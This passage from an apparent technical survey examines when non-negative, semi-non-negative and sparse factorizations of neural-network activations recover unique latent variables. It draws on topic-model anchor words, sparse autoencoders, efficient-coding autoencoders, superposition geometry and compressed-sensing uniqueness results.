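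One of their examples is a table of self-assessed health by gender. Men make up 54.8% of the people in "very good" health and 37.9% of those in "very bad" health. Many different pairs of components fit the table exactly. One pair is the "very good" and "very bad" groups themselves, which gives a separable factorization with the other groups as mixtures of the two. Another pair has one all-male component and one all-female component. The table is therefore a counterexample to the separability theorem as Qi and van der Heijden word it, because their wording omits the restriction to separable factorizations.

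Latent Dirichlet allocation, which is not on their list, adds an assumption about how the mixtures vary between documents, and such assumptions can replace anchors. In *A Practical Algorithm*, Arora and colleagues mention a method that recovers topics without anchors from triples of words. The method assumes that topics are uncorrelated, but they note that economics appears with politics more often than with cooking.

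### Imperfect anchors

Real topics probably have near-anchors more often than exact ones. *Learning Topic Models*, the earlier paper by Arora and colleagues, cites evidence that fitted topics are usually separable, while Qi and van der Heijden write that separability rarely holds in practice. An experiment in *A Practical Algorithm* supports the doubts about exact anchors. Arora and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 1,100 conference abstracts, generated artificial documents from those topics, and gave their original recovery method the exact co-occurrence matrix. The method still made errors, but the error fell to zero when they gave every topic an artificial anchor word.

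Anchors also need to be fairly common. *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus* (2014) gives the example of "run" as an anchor for baseball. If the required probability is 0.1, at least a tenth of the words on baseball must be "run", and no other topic can use the word. Anchors can be rarer, but Arora and colleagues then require more documents. The main term in that number grows as r⁶/p⁶, where r is the number of topics and p is the minimum probability of an anchor in its topic, so halving p multiplies the term by 64.

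Suppose the anchor in the example isn't exact, and politics uses "soccer" with probability 0.04, "senate" with 0.40 and "campaign" with 0.56. The algorithm still takes "soccer" as an anchor and attributes every use of it to sports. It recovers sports correctly, but returns politics as 0.42 "senate" and 0.58 "campaign". A purely political document then gets a code of 5% sports. The fit is still exact, so these mistakes don't show up in the reconstruction error.

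Arora and colleagues bound this kind of error. Dividing a near-anchor's probability in each wrong topic by its probability in the right one gives a set of fractions, and ε is the sum of these fractions over all near-anchors. If ε is below 0.1 and Q is exact, the absolute errors in any one topic add up to at most 6ε. In the example, ε is 0.05, so the bound is 0.3, while the actual error is 0.08. But because ε covers all topics, with a thousand topics the fractions for the average near-anchor would have to total less than 0.0001.

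The theorem for the faster algorithm requires Q to have very little noise. If every corner is at least γ away from the region spanned by the other corners, the error in any row must stay below γ³/(20r), which is 5 × 10⁻⁸ for γ = 0.1 and r = 1,000 topics. As with minimum-volume NMF, this is a worst-case bound and far too pessimistic for ordinary corpora. On artificial documents based on *New York Times* articles, the faster algorithm recovered topics about as well as a standard method, and better when there were many documents.

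*Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) lists some weaker versions of separability, but notes that many anchor-based algorithms do not obviously extend to them.

### Neurons and inputs as anchors

In a network, neurons correspond to words, inputs to documents, and latent variables to topics. An anchor word is then a neuron that only one latent variable affects. Transposing the data matrix swaps the roles of neurons and inputs, so the anchor becomes a pure input, on which only one latent variable is active.

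These assumptions can give different answers on the same data. In the three-word example, assuming anchor words gives sports and politics as the topics, while assuming pure documents gives the two kinds of document. Both answers fit the data exactly, so a researcher would need some other reason to prefer one.

A network with superposition can't have an anchor neuron for every latent variable, because it has more variables than neurons and each neuron can anchor at most one. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) trained an SAE with 49,152 components on text embeddings, which represent each short passage as a vector of 768 numbers. If every component stood for a latent variable, at least 48,384 of them, or 98%, would have no anchor among the 768 coordinates.

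The real limit is stricter, because an anchor neuron must be zero in all the other directions. If q variables have anchor neurons, the remaining r − q directions can be nonzero only in the other d − q neurons. If all 768 coordinates were anchors, the directions for the other variables would be zero everywhere. Topic models, by contrast, have many candidate anchor words. Arora and colleagues describe typical applications as having thousands or tens of thousands of words and 50 to 100 topics.

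Another obstacle is that anchor neurons help only if the directions are non-negative. Otherwise, any r linearly independent rows of X could serve as the anchors, and there would be no way to tell which were correct. Pure inputs instead require non-negative codes, which SAEs already have. Saha and colleagues note that the activations and the directions can then have either sign.

Engineers could also build a network to have anchors. In *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, Zhao and Li (2026) study dual encoders, which pass two inputs, such as an image and a caption, through separate networks and score the pair by the inner product of the outputs. As with A and S, an invertible matrix can mix the outputs without changing any score. Zhao and Li conclude that if both outputs are non-negative and separable, only order and scale remain free. However, such a network cannot represent negatively correlated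 patterns.

### Are there pure inputs in a language model?

There are far more inputs than latent variables, so the numbers alone don't rule out pure inputs. How likely they are depends mainly on how many variables are active at once. Girrbach and Akata set their text SAE to allow an average of 32 active components per embedding. This training setting doesn't measure how many true variables are active, but it is useful for a rough calculation.

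Suppose that 32 variables are active on average and that each switches on independently of the others. The chance that an input is pure, meaning that exactly one variable is active, is then about 32·e⁻³², or 4 × 10⁻¹³. A data set of 480 million embeddings would probably contain no pure inputs, let alone one for each of 49,152 variables. If only 5 variables were active on average, about 3% of inputs would be pure, and equally common variables would have around 330 pure inputs each. They would have about one each if the average were between 11 and 12.

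Latent variables in language are not independent, which could change these numbers in either direction. Very simple inputs may activate few variables, but even a one-word prompt presumably has a language, a part of speech and a position, and a network may represent all three. An SAE's constant term can absorb a variable that is always equally active, but not one that varies. If a specific variable, such as "dog", never occurs without a more general one, such as "animal", then the specific variable has no pure inputs, however much text researchers collect.

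The purest available input may still be useful. Suppose one variable has strength 1 and 31 others have strength 0.1, with all their directions perpendicular and equally long. The cosine similarity between the input and the first variable's direction is 0.87, which might be high enough to name the variable. If all 32 variables are equally strong, the similarity is 0.18.

Even if every variable had a pure input, the decomposition might not recover them all, because the theorem also requires each variable's direction to be an edge of the cone that the data fill. If the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a pure input for the third variable lies between the other two directions and can't be told apart from a mixture of the first two variables. Saha and colleagues allow more components than the rank of the data only if the cone has as many edges as there are components.

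### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata link SAEs to topic models more directly than this analogy does, by deriving the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty from a topic model for embeddings. Their model draws a topic mixture θ and a number of contributions. For each contribution, it draws a topic, a vector near that topic's direction, and a strength. It then adds the scaled vectors and Gaussian noise to produce the embedding x.

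The derivation makes three assumptions. Each embedding is the sum of very many small contributions, all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction, and the total strengths of different topics are independent once the mixture is fixed. The code is then z = tθ, where t is the total strength. Apart from a constant, the negative log-probability of a code given the embedding is

‖x − Az‖²/(2σ²) + βt + (1 − κ) log t + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ.

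Here σ² is the variance of the noise, β and κ describe how the total strength varies, and the αₖ describe how the mixtures vary. Setting κ and every αₖ to 1 removes the last two terms. The entries of θ sum to 1, so t equals ‖z‖₁, and the remaining terms are the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. Minimizing the loss over codes therefore gives the most probable code under this model. For TopK SAEs, Girrbach and Akata replace the assumption of many small contributions with a fixed number of active topics, which the encoder selects.

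One step in the derivation looks weak, because Girrbach and Akata justify writing the code as tθ by assuming that κ is large, but the L1 loss requires κ = 1. The derivation is better read as an explanation of the assumptions behind the penalty than as evidence that embeddings arise this way.

Even if the model were exactly right, the anchor-word guarantee would not follow. That guarantee depends on the data containing anchors and on an algorithm that searches for them. Minimizing the SAE loss neither requires anchors nor involves searching for them. The derivation concerns the most probable code for a given dictionary and doesn't establish that only one dictionary minimizes the loss.

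The assumptions behind the L1 loss make pure inputs practically impossible. They set every αₖ to 1, which makes all mixtures equally likely, and a mixture drawn at random then gives every topic some weight. With only ten topics, the chance that a particular topic has more than 90% of the weight is 10⁻⁹, and it shrinks tenfold with every topic added. The variables in the model are never exactly zero, but the SAE's codes contain zeros because the most probable code often does.

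Girrbach and Akata also tested SAEs as practical topic models. They learned a word distribution for each component, merged the components into 50 to 500 topics, and had a language model rate how well the top words of each topic belonged together. Averaged over five text data sets, SAEs scored 77 out of 100 with 50 topics, and the next best method scored 70. With 500 topics, the scores were 71 and 60, respectively. These results suggest SAEs are good at finding themes in a collection of texts. The results are weak evidence about individual components, because the components were merged before the rating and a coherent topic is not necessarily a true one. Girrbach and Akata interpret components as themes rather than as mechanisms for steering a model.

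### Reading topics from a linear autoencoder's weights

*Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders* (Srisoparp and Ponnoprat, 2026) proves a connection between the trained weights and the true topics for one much simpler kind of autoencoder, a family of recommendation systems whose best-known member is EASE. A topic here is a group of items, such as films or books, that tend to appeal to the same users. EASE takes a table of which users chose which items and learns a weight from each item to every other item, so that it can predict each of a user's choices from the others. The best weights have an exact formula, based on the inverse of the item co-occurrence matrix.

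The proof starts from the expected co-occurrence matrix, which equals βΦβᵀ + D after corrections for popular items and very active users. Here β holds the strength of each item in each of K topics, Φ corresponds to R in the word model, and D is diagonal. Adding EASE's regularization and inverting the result gives a diagonal matrix minus a rank-K matrix. The columns of the rank-K matrix span the same space as the topics, up to a known kind of rescaling of the items. Its off-diagonal entries can be read from the weights, and under a further condition on β, which requires at least 2K + 1 items, they determine the missing diagonal.

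At this point the weights determine only the span of the topics, so the topics are still mixed by an unknown invertible matrix. The anchor assumption, that each topic has an item belonging to no other topic, removes the mixing because the space then has only one separable non-negative basis, up to order and scale.

The exact result needs the expected co-occurrences, which nobody observes. With real data, Srisoparp and Ponnoprat skip the step that fills in the diagonal and bound the resulting error in the span. Part of the bound shrinks as the estimate of the co-occurrence matrix improves, but the rest remains. In simulations with 400 items, five topics that each had an anchor, and up to 10 million users, the error levelled off at the predicted value. On six real data sets, topics from an improved version of EASE scored higher than those from every dedicated topic model tested on a combined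 measure of coherence and diversity. Some topics were genres, such as 1990s horror films, and others were single bands, such as Metallica. The measure doesn't show whether these are the true topics or whether each has an anchor.

An SAE trained on a language model differs from EASE in the ways that matter most for this proof. EASE is linear, has no hidden layer, and has an exact formula for its best weights. The real data sets also had 5,000 items each and only 5 to 30 topics, so it is at least plausible that every topic has an item of its own. An SAE usually has many more components than the layer has neurons, so not every component can have its own neuron.

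## What changes when activations can be negative

Whether activations can be negative depends on where in a network a researcher reads them. Activations taken straight after a ReLU are never negative, but most activations in language models can have either sign. The layers of these models communicate through the *residual stream*, a vector to which each layer adds its output, which can be negative. Researchers also study the *MLP layers*, in which a wide row of neurons processes each token separately. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative. Neurons in newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 multiply two numbers, so their activations can be strongly negative.

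Plain NMF can't fit negative activations. It can also be wrong for ReLU activations, because a latent variable may lower a neuron's activation without pushing it below zero. For instance, the directions (2, 2) and (0, −1) add up to (2, 1), which has no negative entries. Semi-NMF allows directions with negative entries and requires only the codes to be non-negative.

### What semi-NMF leaves open

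Semi-NMF removes the outer limit on the cone, and *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) shows that little constraint remains. Any factorization with k components, whose codes may have any sign, can be given nonnegative codes by adding one more direction equal to minus the sum of the others. The k + 1 directions then sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all of an input's codes doesn't change the reconstruction, and a large enough amount makes them all nonnegative.

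With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the data point (−2, 1) has the code (−2, 1). We can add a third direction, (−1, −1), which is the negative of their sum, with an activation of 0. Adding 2 to all three activations then gives the code (0, 3, 2), which is non-negative and still reproduces the point. The same method works for any two directions that span the plane, so with one spare component, requiring non-negative codes doesn't rule out any of the possible mixtures.

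Without a spare component, requiring non-negative codes rules out some datasets. Gillis and Kumar prove that an exact semi-NMF with as many components as the rank of the data exists if and only if some flat boundary through the origin has all the non-zero data points strictly on one side. This condition is easy to check on the data, which is rare in this field. If no such boundary exists, the latent variables can't have both non-negative codes and linearly independent directions. Finding such a boundary shows that a factorization exists, but not that it is unique.

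Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that the minimum-volume criterion with fixed totals gives a unique answer if the codes are sufficiently scattered and the directions are linearly independent. Their proof fixes each variable's total at 1. If S holds the true codes and A is the true dictionary, any rival codes have the form MS for some invertible matrix M. Each row m of M must give a non-negative activation on every input, and with scattered codes this forces the length of m to be at most the sum of its entries. That sum is the rival variable's total, which is 1. Since |det M| is at most the product of the row lengths, |det M| ≤ 1. The rival dictionary AM⁻¹ therefore has a Gram determinant, det(AᵀA)/(det M)², at least as large as the true dictionary's det(AᵀA), and the two are equal only if M reorders the variables.

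### A condition that is both necessary and sufficient

Scattered codes are enough for this criterion, but the proof doesn't show that they are necessary. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues obtain a condition that is both, for a different criterion borrowed from theoretical neuroscience. They study a *non-negative affine autoencoder*, which has to

minimize ⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

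subject to z = W_in x + b_in, x = W_out z + b_out and z ≥ 0.

Here x is an activation vector, z is its code, and the angle brackets mean an average over inputs. The first term is the energy of the code and the second is the size of the weights. The data follow x = As, where the latent variables s may have either sign and the columns of A are linearly independent, which rules out superposition. Unlike an SAE, this autoencoder has no ReLU. Its biases must be large enough to keep every activation non-negative, and it must reconstruct the data exactly.

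The autoencoder recovers the latent variables if each hidden unit depends on at most one variable and every variable has a unit. It recovers them only up to a shift, because a unit's activation is proportional to the variable minus its lowest value. An activation of zero means the variable is at its minimum, which isn't necessarily zero.

To state the condition, subtract each variable's mean and, where necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is at least as close to zero as its maximum. Call the centred codes s̄, the minimum of variable j mⱼ, and the covariance matrix Σ. Let G = AᵀA, which holds the inner products between directions. Then define a diagonal matrix D and a matrix F:

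Dⱼⱼ = √[(Σⱼⱼ + mⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) / (λGⱼⱼ)]

F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ

The equation xᵀF⁻¹x = 1 usually describes an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The variables are *tightly scattered* if

1. the convex hull of the centred codes (the smallest convex region around them) contains the ellipse, and
2. the boundary of the hull touches the ellipse only where the ellipse reaches furthest along an axis.

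Dorrell and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers the variables if and only if they are tightly scattered. The diagonal entries of F are always mⱼ², so the ellipse just reaches each variable's minimum. The ellipse's tilt depends on the off-diagonal entries, which combine the covariances with the overlap between directions.

The proof starts from the cheapest solution with one variable per unit. It then asks whether the cost would fall if the network gained a weakly active unit that responds to a mixture w of the variables. The cost can't fall as long as

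(min w·s̄)² ≥ wᵀFw,

where the minimum is over inputs. Such small changes are enough to settle the matter because the problem becomes convex when it is rewritten in terms of the inner products between the codes of every pair of inputs. A convex problem has no local minimum that isn't also a global one. Unfortunately, the rewritten problem is NP-hard to solve, so the result doesn't come with a fast algorithm.

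### Range and independence

The condition is easier to understand when the directions are perpendicular, a case that Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues had already solved in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024). A unit needs a bias just large enough to cancel its lowest input. If one unit encodes the sum of two variables and both can be at their minimum together, its bias must be the sum of the two separate biases. Once squared, this combined bias takes more energy than the biases of two separate units, because (b₁ + b₂)² is greater than b₁² + b₂². If the two minima never occur together, the shared bias can be smaller, and mixing may save energy.

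Suppose two variables each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and all nine combinations are equally common, so the codes form a square. The mixture s₁ + s₂ has a lowest value of −2, so its squared bias is 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate units. Every other mixture also does worse than the separate units, so the autoencoder recovers the variables.

Removing the corner (−1, −1) leaves eight points whose lowest sum is −1, or −1.25 after centring, so the mixed unit's squared bias falls to 1.56. The variables are now slightly negatively correlated, which lowers the mixed unit's penalty by another 0.28, to 1.28. Each separate unit can encode its variable with the sign reversed, using a bias of 0.875, which gives the two units a combined penalty of 1.53. The mixed unit's penalty is lower, so the optimal code mixes the variables.

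The third row of the table keeps only the four corners, but the variables now agree on 99% of inputs. Each of the two corners where they disagree accounts for 0.5%. The mixture most likely to be mistaken for a variable is then the difference s₁ − s₂.

| Codes | Correlation | Mixture | Cost if mixed | Cost if separate | Variables recovered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full square | 0 | s₁ + s₂ | 4 | 2 | Yes |
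| One corner missing | −0.23 | s₁ + s₂ | 1.28 | 1.53 | No |
| Four corners, mostly in agreement | 0.98 | s₁ − s₂ | 2.04 | 2 | Yes |

A correlation of 0.98 does no harm here, but a correlation of −0.23 does when it comes from a missing corner, so the range of the variables matters and their independence doesn't. By contrast, *independent component analysis*, a classic method for separating mixed signals, assumes that the latent variables are statistically independent and searches for the linear transformation whose outputs are as independent as possible. The third data set violates that assumption. When directions are perpendicular, independence is sufficient for the energy criterion because independent variables eventually take every combination of their extreme values, but a much weaker condition would also be sufficient.

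Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues tested this on many synthetic data sets. Their inequalities correctly predicted which ones would give mixed codes, but a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. They also trained a non-linear ReLU network, with penalties on its activity and weights, to output which region of an image contained a bright pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing corner combinations of the two outputs made the hidden units mix them. Correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing for the same amount of statistical dependence, and removing the diagonal caused none. These results are encouraging because they agree with the theorem even though it doesn't cover this network.

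The third row of the table also shows a weakness of the exact theory, which gives a corner with 0.5% of the inputs as much weight as one with 49.5%. Dorrell and colleagues find that when the autoencoder can trade accuracy for lower energy, it ignores very rare points. A combination that almost never occurs may therefore be as bad for recovery as one that never occurs. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends tight scattering to imperfect reconstruction, and in its simulations stronger regularization turned a separated code into a mixed one.

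Nested variables are missing a corner by definition, because the narrower variable is never on without the broader one. Suppose "animal" is on for 20% of inputs and "dog" for 10%, always together with "animal". Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. Two separate units have an average energy of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while a unit that responds to animals other than dogs has an average energy of only 0.1. The inequality fails and the autoencoder mixes the variables, so nested variables are still a problem under the new criterion, as they are for NMF.

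### How overlapping directions change the answer

When two true directions point partly the same way, their sum is longer than it would be if they were perpendicular. A unit that represents both can write along this sum, so it needs smaller output weights for the same effect. The penalty on weights favours such units and can therefore cause mixing even when no corner is missing. If the directions point partly opposite ways, the penalty instead favours mixtures of the form s₁ − s₂.

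Take two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, and two variables with the same variance v and the same minimum m. The definition of F then gives

F₁₂ = c(v + m² + 2λ/(1 − c²)) − Σ₁₂.

On the full square, the autoencoder keeps the variables separate as long as F₁₂ is between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.1, it recovers the variables at a cosine of 0.5, where F₁₂ is 0.97, but mixes them at a cosine of 0.6, where F₁₂ is 1.19. The "red" and "triangle" directions from the linear model, (2, 0) and (1, 1), have a cosine of 0.71, and the autoencoder would mix them on the full square for any value of λ.

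With the missing corner, overlap has the opposite effect. F₁₂ must be at most 0.016 to prevent the mixture s₁ + s₂, but perpendicular directions give 0.14. A cosine of −0.1 lowers it to −0.02, so the autoencoder recovers the variables. The missing corner favours the sum and the weights favour the difference, so the two effects roughly cancel. In simulations by Dorrell and colleagues, overlap causes mixing in one data set and prevents it in another.

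The formula strictly limits how much the directions of sparse variables can overlap. Suppose two independent variables are each on, with strength 1, for a fraction p of inputs, and off otherwise. For them to stay separate, the cosine between their directions can't exceed p, however small λ is. If each is on for 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.01, whereas two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size. The limit is strict because a mixed unit uses extra energy only when both variables are on, which happens on one input in 10,000. These figures suggest that an energy penalty is a poor way to find sparse variables with overlapping directions, but they don't carry over to SAEs, which use a different penalty and encoder.

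### Factorizing the activations of trained networks

Researchers first applied NMF to networks with ReLUs, whose outputs are non-negative. *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a 2019 EPFL thesis, factorizes the activations of convolutional networks trained to recognize objects. One factor gives heatmaps of the image regions that the network encodes similarly, and the other describes each image as a collection of concepts. The heatmaps picked out parts of objects, which broke down further into sub-parts. They also located and outlined objects at least about as well as specialized methods, even though the network was trained only on whole-image labels. These results show that the factors are useful but don't establish that they are unique.

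For language models, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply semi-NMF to the activations inside MLP layers. They start with random directions and random codes between 0 and 1, and then repeat three steps:

1. *Update the directions.* With the codes fixed, the best directions have an exact least-squares formula, to which they add a small term for numerical stability.
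2. *Update the codes.* With the directions fixed, they multiply each activation by a non-negative factor that reduces the reconstruction error.
3. *Make the directions sparse.* In each direction, they keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values (5% for GPT-2) and set the rest to zero.

The third step limits each component to a few neurons, whereas an SAE limits each input to a few components. Multiplying a component's direction by the MLP layer's output weights then shows what the component adds to the residual stream.

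Gillis and Kumar point out that in step 2, an activation that reaches zero can never change again, because each update multiplies the current value. These updates never increase the error, but they aren't guaranteed to stop at a point where no small change would reduce it. Step 3 can increase the error, because deleting entries can make the fit worse.

Shafran and colleagues used semi-NMF to fit 100 to 400 components to activations from layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small on 200 short sentences about 20 concepts. A language model described each component from the inputs that activated it most, then wrote new sentences that fit the description and neutral ones that didn't. More than 75% of the components matched the fitting sentences more closely than the neutral ones. The components did about as well as or better than large public SAEs, and they outperformed SAEs with 100 components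 trained on the same 200 sentences. These small SAEs were hard to train, and their components were active either too often or never, so that comparison mainly shows that semi-NMF works better with very little data.

In a second test, Shafran and colleagues added each component's direction to the activations of Llama and Gemma while the model continued the phrase "I think that". A language model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The researchers tried several strengths and both signs, and kept each component's best score. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested, and often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. This is good evidence that the directions influence the output as their descriptions suggest. But adding a "red triangle" direction would also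 make a model write about red things, so the test is weak evidence that these are the true directions.

None of this addresses uniqueness. Shafran and colleagues assume that concepts add up linearly with non-negative strengths, and they justify non-negative codes by pointing to the interpretable parts that NMF finds in images. They don't test whether the codes are scattered, and their method has no volume or energy criterion for choosing between exact fits. The sparse directions may narrow the choice, but no theorem described so far covers that constraint. They acknowledge that different starting points could lead to different solutions and that they didn't compare starting points rigorously. Rerunning the method from several random starts would be an easy first check.

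Their most interesting finding is that components for specific concepts combine into components for broader ones. They factorized the dictionary for GPT-2 Small repeatedly, using fewer components each time. Components for single days merged into groups such as the weekend, and finally into "day of the week". The components for the seven days shared a core set of neurons, and each also had some of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core neurons raised the *logits* (the scores that determine the next word) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the logits of the other days in 40 of 42 cases.

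Shafran and colleagues conclude that when a large SAE replaces a general component with several specific ones, it may be reflecting how the network builds concepts from groups of neurons. Their experiment shows that the shared neurons promote weekdays in general, but it leaves the same ambiguity as the torso in the Swimmer images. The network could have a general variable for "day of the week" as well as the seven specific ones, or it could have only seven variables whose directions overlap. Factorizing again with fewer components can't distinguish the two, because a dictionary too small for seven separate days has to merge them in either case.

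## How sparsity replaces separability when variables outnumber dimensions

Most of the theorems so far require linearly independent directions, so they allow at most as many latent variables as a layer has units. Language models probably have far more variables than that, and researchers choose SAE widths accordingly. Once directions outnumber dimensions, the geometry of cones usually no longer helps make the decomposition unique. Uniqueness then has to come from sparsity, meaning that few variables are active on any one input.

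### How superposition works

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes superposition as a tradeoff in which almost perpendicular directions give the network extra capacity but cause occasional interference. Suppose three variables share a layer with two units, and their directions are 120 degrees apart: (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The next layer can read each variable by taking the inner product of the activations with its direction and applying a ReLU. When only the first variable is active, at strength 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving the correct readout, (1, 0, 0). When the first two variables are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. When all three are equally strong, they cancel and the activations are zero.

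If three variables are each independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active on only about 1% of the inputs that have any active variable. The network can therefore store all three in two dimensions and rarely misread them. Elhage and colleagues trained small autoencoders on sparse inputs and found arrangements like this one. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) later proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of such autoencoders for activation functions that raise their input to a power. The bounds are tight when the inputs are very sparse.

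Recovering the three variables is a sparse coding problem, like the one Olshausen and Field studied for natural images in 1996, and it requires a decomposition with more components than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that adding components only supplies candidate directions and doesn't establish that the network itself uses them.

### Why the cone has no edges

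The three directions add up to zero, so the cone of their non-negative combinations is the whole plane and has no edges. Separability, scattered codes and minimum volume all rely on a cone that fits closely around the data, and here there isn't one. Pure inputs don't help either, because we can't identify them from non-negativity alone. For example, the activations (0, 1) have the code (1, 0, 0), but also (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and every other code of the form (1 + t, t, t) with t ≥ 0.

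Wendel's theorem, from 1962, shows how common this is. Draw r directions at random in d dimensions, from a distribution that is symmetric around the origin and never makes d of them linearly dependent. The probability that they all lie on one side of some flat boundary through the origin is

P = [C(r − 1, 0) + C(r − 1, 1) + … + C(r − 1, d − 1)] / 2ʳ⁻¹,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. This is also the probability that r − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. If no such boundary exists, the directions surround the origin and their cone is the whole space. With r = 2d, the probability of a boundary is exactly one half. In 512 dimensions it is about 1% for 1,100 directions and 2 in 10 million for 1,200.

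When the number of directions, r, is below 2d, non-negativity can still make a code unique. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) uses Wendel's theorem to find when a code with k active variables is the only non-negative code for its activations, given a known random dictionary. The probability of uniqueness drops sharply near k = 2d − r. With 512 dimensions and 768 directions, a code with 200 active variables is unique about 99% of the time, and a code with 256 is unique half of the time. With 1,200 directions, even a pure input almost always has other non-negative codes.

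Real directions aren't random, most obviously in layers that end in a ReLU. Their activations are never negative, so the directions of all variables that have pure inputs lie on one side of a boundary. *Random Cones in High Dimensions I* (Godland, Kabluchko and Thäle, 2020) recounts a theorem about random directions that happen to lie on one side. If r is well above 2d, the expected share of directions that are still edges of the cone is about 2d/r. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, about a quarter are edges, and the rest lie inside the cone, where a pure input looks just like a mixture.

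### When sparse codes are unique

Sparsity can single out one code when non-negativity allows several. In the example with three directions, only one of the codes (1 + t, t, t) has a single active variable. More generally, a code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. If two k-sparse codes s and s′ give the same activations, then A(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. So if zero is the only 2k-sparse vector that A maps to zero, s and s′ must be equal. The converse also holds if the entries of a code can have either sign, because any non-zero 2k-sparse vector that A maps to zero is the difference between two different k-sparse codes with the same activations.

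The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k. The spark can't be more than d + 1, so k can be at most d/2. Random directions have a spark of d + 1 with probability 1, so in 512 dimensions they allow up to 256 active variables, however many directions there are.

The three directions at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only k = 1. If codes are non-negative, however, no two different codes with at most two active variables can produce the same activations, because the only way to change a code without changing the activations is to add the same amount to all three entries. The spark condition is stricter than an SAE needs because it also requires codes with negative entries to be distinguishable.

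A large spark is a weak guarantee when the data contain noise. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are linearly independent, but a small error in the activations can shift most of the strength from one to the other. The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) strengthens the condition. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse vector z and some δ below 1, so that any small set of directions behaves almost as if it were perpendicular. Uniqueness needs only the lower bound, for 2k-sparse vectors, which we can write as ‖Az‖ ≥ γ‖z‖ with γ > 0. If two k-sparse codes both reproduce the activations to within an error e, they then differ by at most 2e/γ. For the pair with a cosine of 0.99, γ is 0.1, so the codes can differ by 20 times the error.

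Random dictionaries usually have the RIP when there are enough dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give the usual requirement from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements:

d ≥ c·k·ln(r/k),

where c is a constant. The number of directions enters only through its logarithm, which is why superposition can hold so many. Take the text SAE of Girrbach and Akata, with 768 dimensions, 49,152 directions and an average of 32 active. Then k·ln(r/k) is about 235, so a random dictionary of that size would meet the requirement if c were no more than about 3.3. Trained dictionaries aren't random, and checking the spark or the RIP of a given dictionary is NP-hard.

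### When the dictionary is unique too

Compressed sensing assumes that the dictionary is known, but interpretability researchers have to learn both the dictionary and the codes from the activations. Hillar and Sommer prove that the spark condition is still enough if the data cover enough combinations of variables. If the data include k + 1 inputs for every set of k variables, with strengths drawn at random, then with probability 1, every dictionary of the same width that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes is the true one, up to order and scale.

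When k = 1, every input is pure. A rival dictionary must also reproduce each input with one component, so each true direction is a multiple of a rival direction. The match is one to one because two true directions that were multiples of the same rival direction would be parallel, and the spark would be 2.

With larger k, the proof needs no pure inputs. Suppose every input has two active variables. The inputs that combine red and triangle lie in one plane, and those that combine red and square lie in another. With enough inputs in the first plane, at least two nonparallel ones must use the same pair of rival directions, so the pair spans that plane. The same is true of the second plane. The two planes meet in a single line, the direction of red. A rival dictionary must reproduce all these planes and their intersections. Hillar and Sommer show that only the true directions do, so red's direction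 can be recovered from inputs that combine it with different shapes.

Hillar and Sommer illustrate the theorem with earlier experiments on photographs. Researchers used a random matrix to compress 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half as many numbers. Sparse coding of the compressed patches gave a dictionary that looked like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the striped patterns that sparse coding normally finds in uncompressed images. The researchers had not chosen the patches to cover every combination, so the theorem's conclusion can hold approximately on real data that don't meet its conditions.

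The theorem's conditions are very hard to meet. For ten variables with two active at a time, 135 inputs are enough, three for each of the 45 possible pairs. For 49,152 variables with 32 active, the theorem requires more than 10¹¹⁶ inputs. Far fewer may be enough, but if some variables are nested, as "dog" is within "animal", some of the required combinations would never appear in any amount of text.

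### What a smaller dictionary costs

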